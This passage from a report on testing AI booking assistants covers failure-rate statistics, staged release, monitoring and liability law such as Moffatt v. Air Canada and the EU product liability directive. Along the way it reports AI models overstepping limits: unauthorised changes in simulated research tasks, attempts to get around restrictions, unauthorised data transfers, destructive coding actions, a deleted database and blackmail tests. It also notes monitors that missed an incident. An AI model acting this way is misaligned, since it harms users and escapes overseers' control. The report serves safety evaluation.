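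- A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. The ban on logging in did nothing to stop the police tip.
- The final submit button needs a block outside the model. Haiku 4.5 had the right instruction and a wrong prediction about the next page.
- A monitor should watch each run as it happens, and be able to stop it.

Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In August, after the earlier security incidents, Anthropic had already advised outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. A company testing a product should also deliberately include some impossible tasks, inside a sealed copy, and count it as a success when the assistant stops and explains the problem. This matters especially for an assistant that plans, because when one option is blocked it tries the next, which may be a way around a restriction.

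A copied airline site used in sealed tests gradually stops resembling the real one, so testers will eventually have to try the assistant on live pages. The first live tests are safer if the assistant has read-only access and cannot submit anything.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the assistant completes *n* independent test jobs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

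(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean runs support the statement "below 1%", and 30,000 support "below 0.01%". Even one failure makes the same statement more expensive:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Runs needed for "below 1%" | Runs needed for "below 0.01%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 470 | about 47,000 |
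| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 630 | about 63,000 |

An assistant that does a million jobs a week with a failure rate of 0.01% would fail 100 times a week. To support a claim of fewer than one failure a week, the company would need three million test runs without a failure.

The company also has to count every run, including those in failed batches. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 runs without a failure. If the engineers run a new batch after each failed one without fixing anything, they have about a 40% chance of getting a batch with no failures within ten tries.

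Runs are often not independent. Testers commonly repeat each task, and an assistant that handles a task correctly once is likely to do so again. If there are *m* runs of each task and the correlation between them is ρ, then roughly:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ)

If each of 30 tasks is run ten times and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. The bound therefore rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

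Failures can also share a cause, which counting runs does not reveal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that all four incidents with misconfigured internet access happened in tests built by the same partner. Similarly, if an airline redesigns its payment page, thousands of customers' assistants may make the same mistake within an hour, even if their average failure rate for the year stays below 0.01%.

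The bound applies only to jobs like those in the test. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 clean runs involved a non-refundable purchase. The bound for those jobs, which customers worry about most, is 1% rather than 0.01%. The company should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of irreversible action.

Tests designed to provoke failures have the opposite problem, because they produce much higher failure rates than customers would see. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs. The researchers warned against using such scenarios, with 20 runs per model, to rank models by safety. Even no failures in 20 runs would leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. Exame also reports that several later Claude models never attempted blackmail in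 a well-known test, but Anthropic cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the result.

### Releasing the assistant in stages

Real customers provide variety that tests lack, and a staged release limits the harm while the company learns from them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sealed pilot to live use, with stricter requirements as the agent gets more autonomy. An assistant that does 90% of jobs correctly and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to an employee who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

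The thresholds below are illustrations, not an industry standard:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Example condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Plan alongside staff, who don't see its choices | No serious error in 3,000 varied cases (bound 0.1%) |
| Read-only | Look things up and make suggestions | Customers or staff accept 95% of suggestions without correction |
| Small reversible actions | Move private calendar entries, place refundable holds | No serious error in 10,000 actions (0.03%), and every trial reversal works |
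| Limited spending | Make purchases of up to $50 without approval | No serious error in 30,000 purchases (0.01%) |
| Wider autonomy | Make larger purchases within the customer's own limits | Continued monitoring, with a return to an earlier stage if errors rise |

In the silent stage, a reviewer can compare the assistant's choice with the employee's without knowing which is which, which is useful because the employee is sometimes wrong. But if the assistant would have asked the customer a question when the employee bought a ticket, nobody learns how the customer would have answered, so the comparison is fair only up to the first point where the two differ.

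A spending limit on each purchase caps the loss from any one failure, even if the estimated failure rate is wrong. With a $50 limit, 100,000 purchases a week and a failure rate of 0.1%, the company would lose at most $5,000 a week. If a shared fault affected every purchase, it could lose $5 million. It therefore also needs a limit on total spending across all customers and an automatic stop if complaints or refunds suddenly rise.

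Some rates that developers publish look much better than these thresholds. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single output from the model, and a job may need dozens. If a job takes 50 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that up to 0.5% of jobs are affected, 50 times the example threshold for limited spending. The published rates also leave out any incidents that the monitoring missed.

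The same summary gives much higher rates for tests designed to provoke trouble. When testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of coding cases, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both sets of figures can help a company choose a model, but neither estimates how often an assistant would buy the wrong ticket, so the company still has to measure that in its own product.

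Test results from one version may not carry over to the next. A new model may propose different options, a new tool may change what the world model has to predict, and a larger search budget may expose errors in the scorer. After any of these changes, the company should rerun the affected component tests and the whole-assistant test, then repeat the silent stage. Some of the tasks should be new, because engineers may have tuned the assistant to the old ones. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests even when the agent hasn't changed, because the websites and databases around it change.

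Meeting a test's score threshold should be a minimum requirement for release, not a sufficient reason for it. Developers can raise a score without fixing the underlying problem, and a company may use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

### Who answers for mistakes

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

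In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one page against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

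Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided the Air Canada case, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The tribunal did not decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline said it had such terms but never produced them. The case also concerned the airline's own chatbot. If a customer's personal assistant misreads an accurate airline page, the airline has a much better defence, and the customer would have to seek compensation from the assistant's developer.

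The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A company can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, which is another reason to retest after updates.

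The directive covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data that people don't use only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover purely financial losses. A customer could therefore claim if a home robot broke her wrist or an assistant deleted her family photos, but not if an assistant bought her an unwanted $400 ticket. The directive also would not cover the deletion of a business database, as in the Replit case. ActuIA adds that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and that no contract term can remove its liability to the victim.

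Countries are at different stages of putting the directive into national law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft law, although the government said it would meet the deadline.

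The EU's AI Act does little to close the gap for money losses. It places mainly transparency duties on chatbots, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Italy has gone further. Since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system there can use new rules on disclosure and presumed causation, and can claim directly from the company's insurer. The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, as recent incidents raise the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to an October report, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

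In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law about contracts, negligence and defective products, so it can differ between states. Federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, but generally not when the consumer gave somebody else the means of access. It is not yet clear how courts will apply this to an AI agent. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA. An assistant's developer may promise to compensate customers, but their bank may not cover the loss.

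Good test records help a company defend itself under either kind of rule. Where a customer has to prove carelessness, as Moffatt did, they help the company show that it took reasonable care. Under the EU directive, careful testing does not excuse a defect, but a company without records will find it harder to answer a claim.

### Failures that tests will miss

One objection to this testing is that it can't find the failures that matter most. Running 300 tests gives a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in 1% of jobs, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.01%. No company can foresee every website, customer and combination of requests. Critics could reasonably conclude that a company should release its assistant early, monitor it closely and pay for the damage it causes.

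Releasing the assistant to a small share of customers first can reveal rare faults. If a company gives it to 1% of its customers, and they use it for 10,000 jobs a week, a fault with a rate of 0.01% will occur about once a week. Monitoring can then find the fault before it affects everybody else, but only if the monitor recognises the failure. Anthropic's first scan for unauthorised internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search rediscovered the missed incident and found no others as serious. A scan after the fact can improve the next version, but it can't undo a purchase, so irreversible actions need a monitor that can block them.

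Compensation can be cheap. If an assistant handled a million jobs a week and made 100 wrong purchases at $400 each, refunds would cost the company $40,000 a week, or 4 cents per job. Promising to refund these losses would fill the gap that the EU directive leaves, give the company a financial reason to fix faults, and encourage customers to report mistakes that the monitor missed. To guard against false claims, the company would need a record of what each customer asked for and approved.

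Money can't repair every kind of harm. A refund can make up for an unwanted ticket, but it can't restore a customer's privacy after the assistant has sent her medical records to a stranger, or recover police time wasted on a false tip. The argument for early release is therefore much stronger for an assistant that places $20 holds than for one that handles medical records or one that moves a robot arm near people. The last two need technical limits on what they can do from the start, because a rare failure that first appeared in live use would hurt somebody before developers could fix it.
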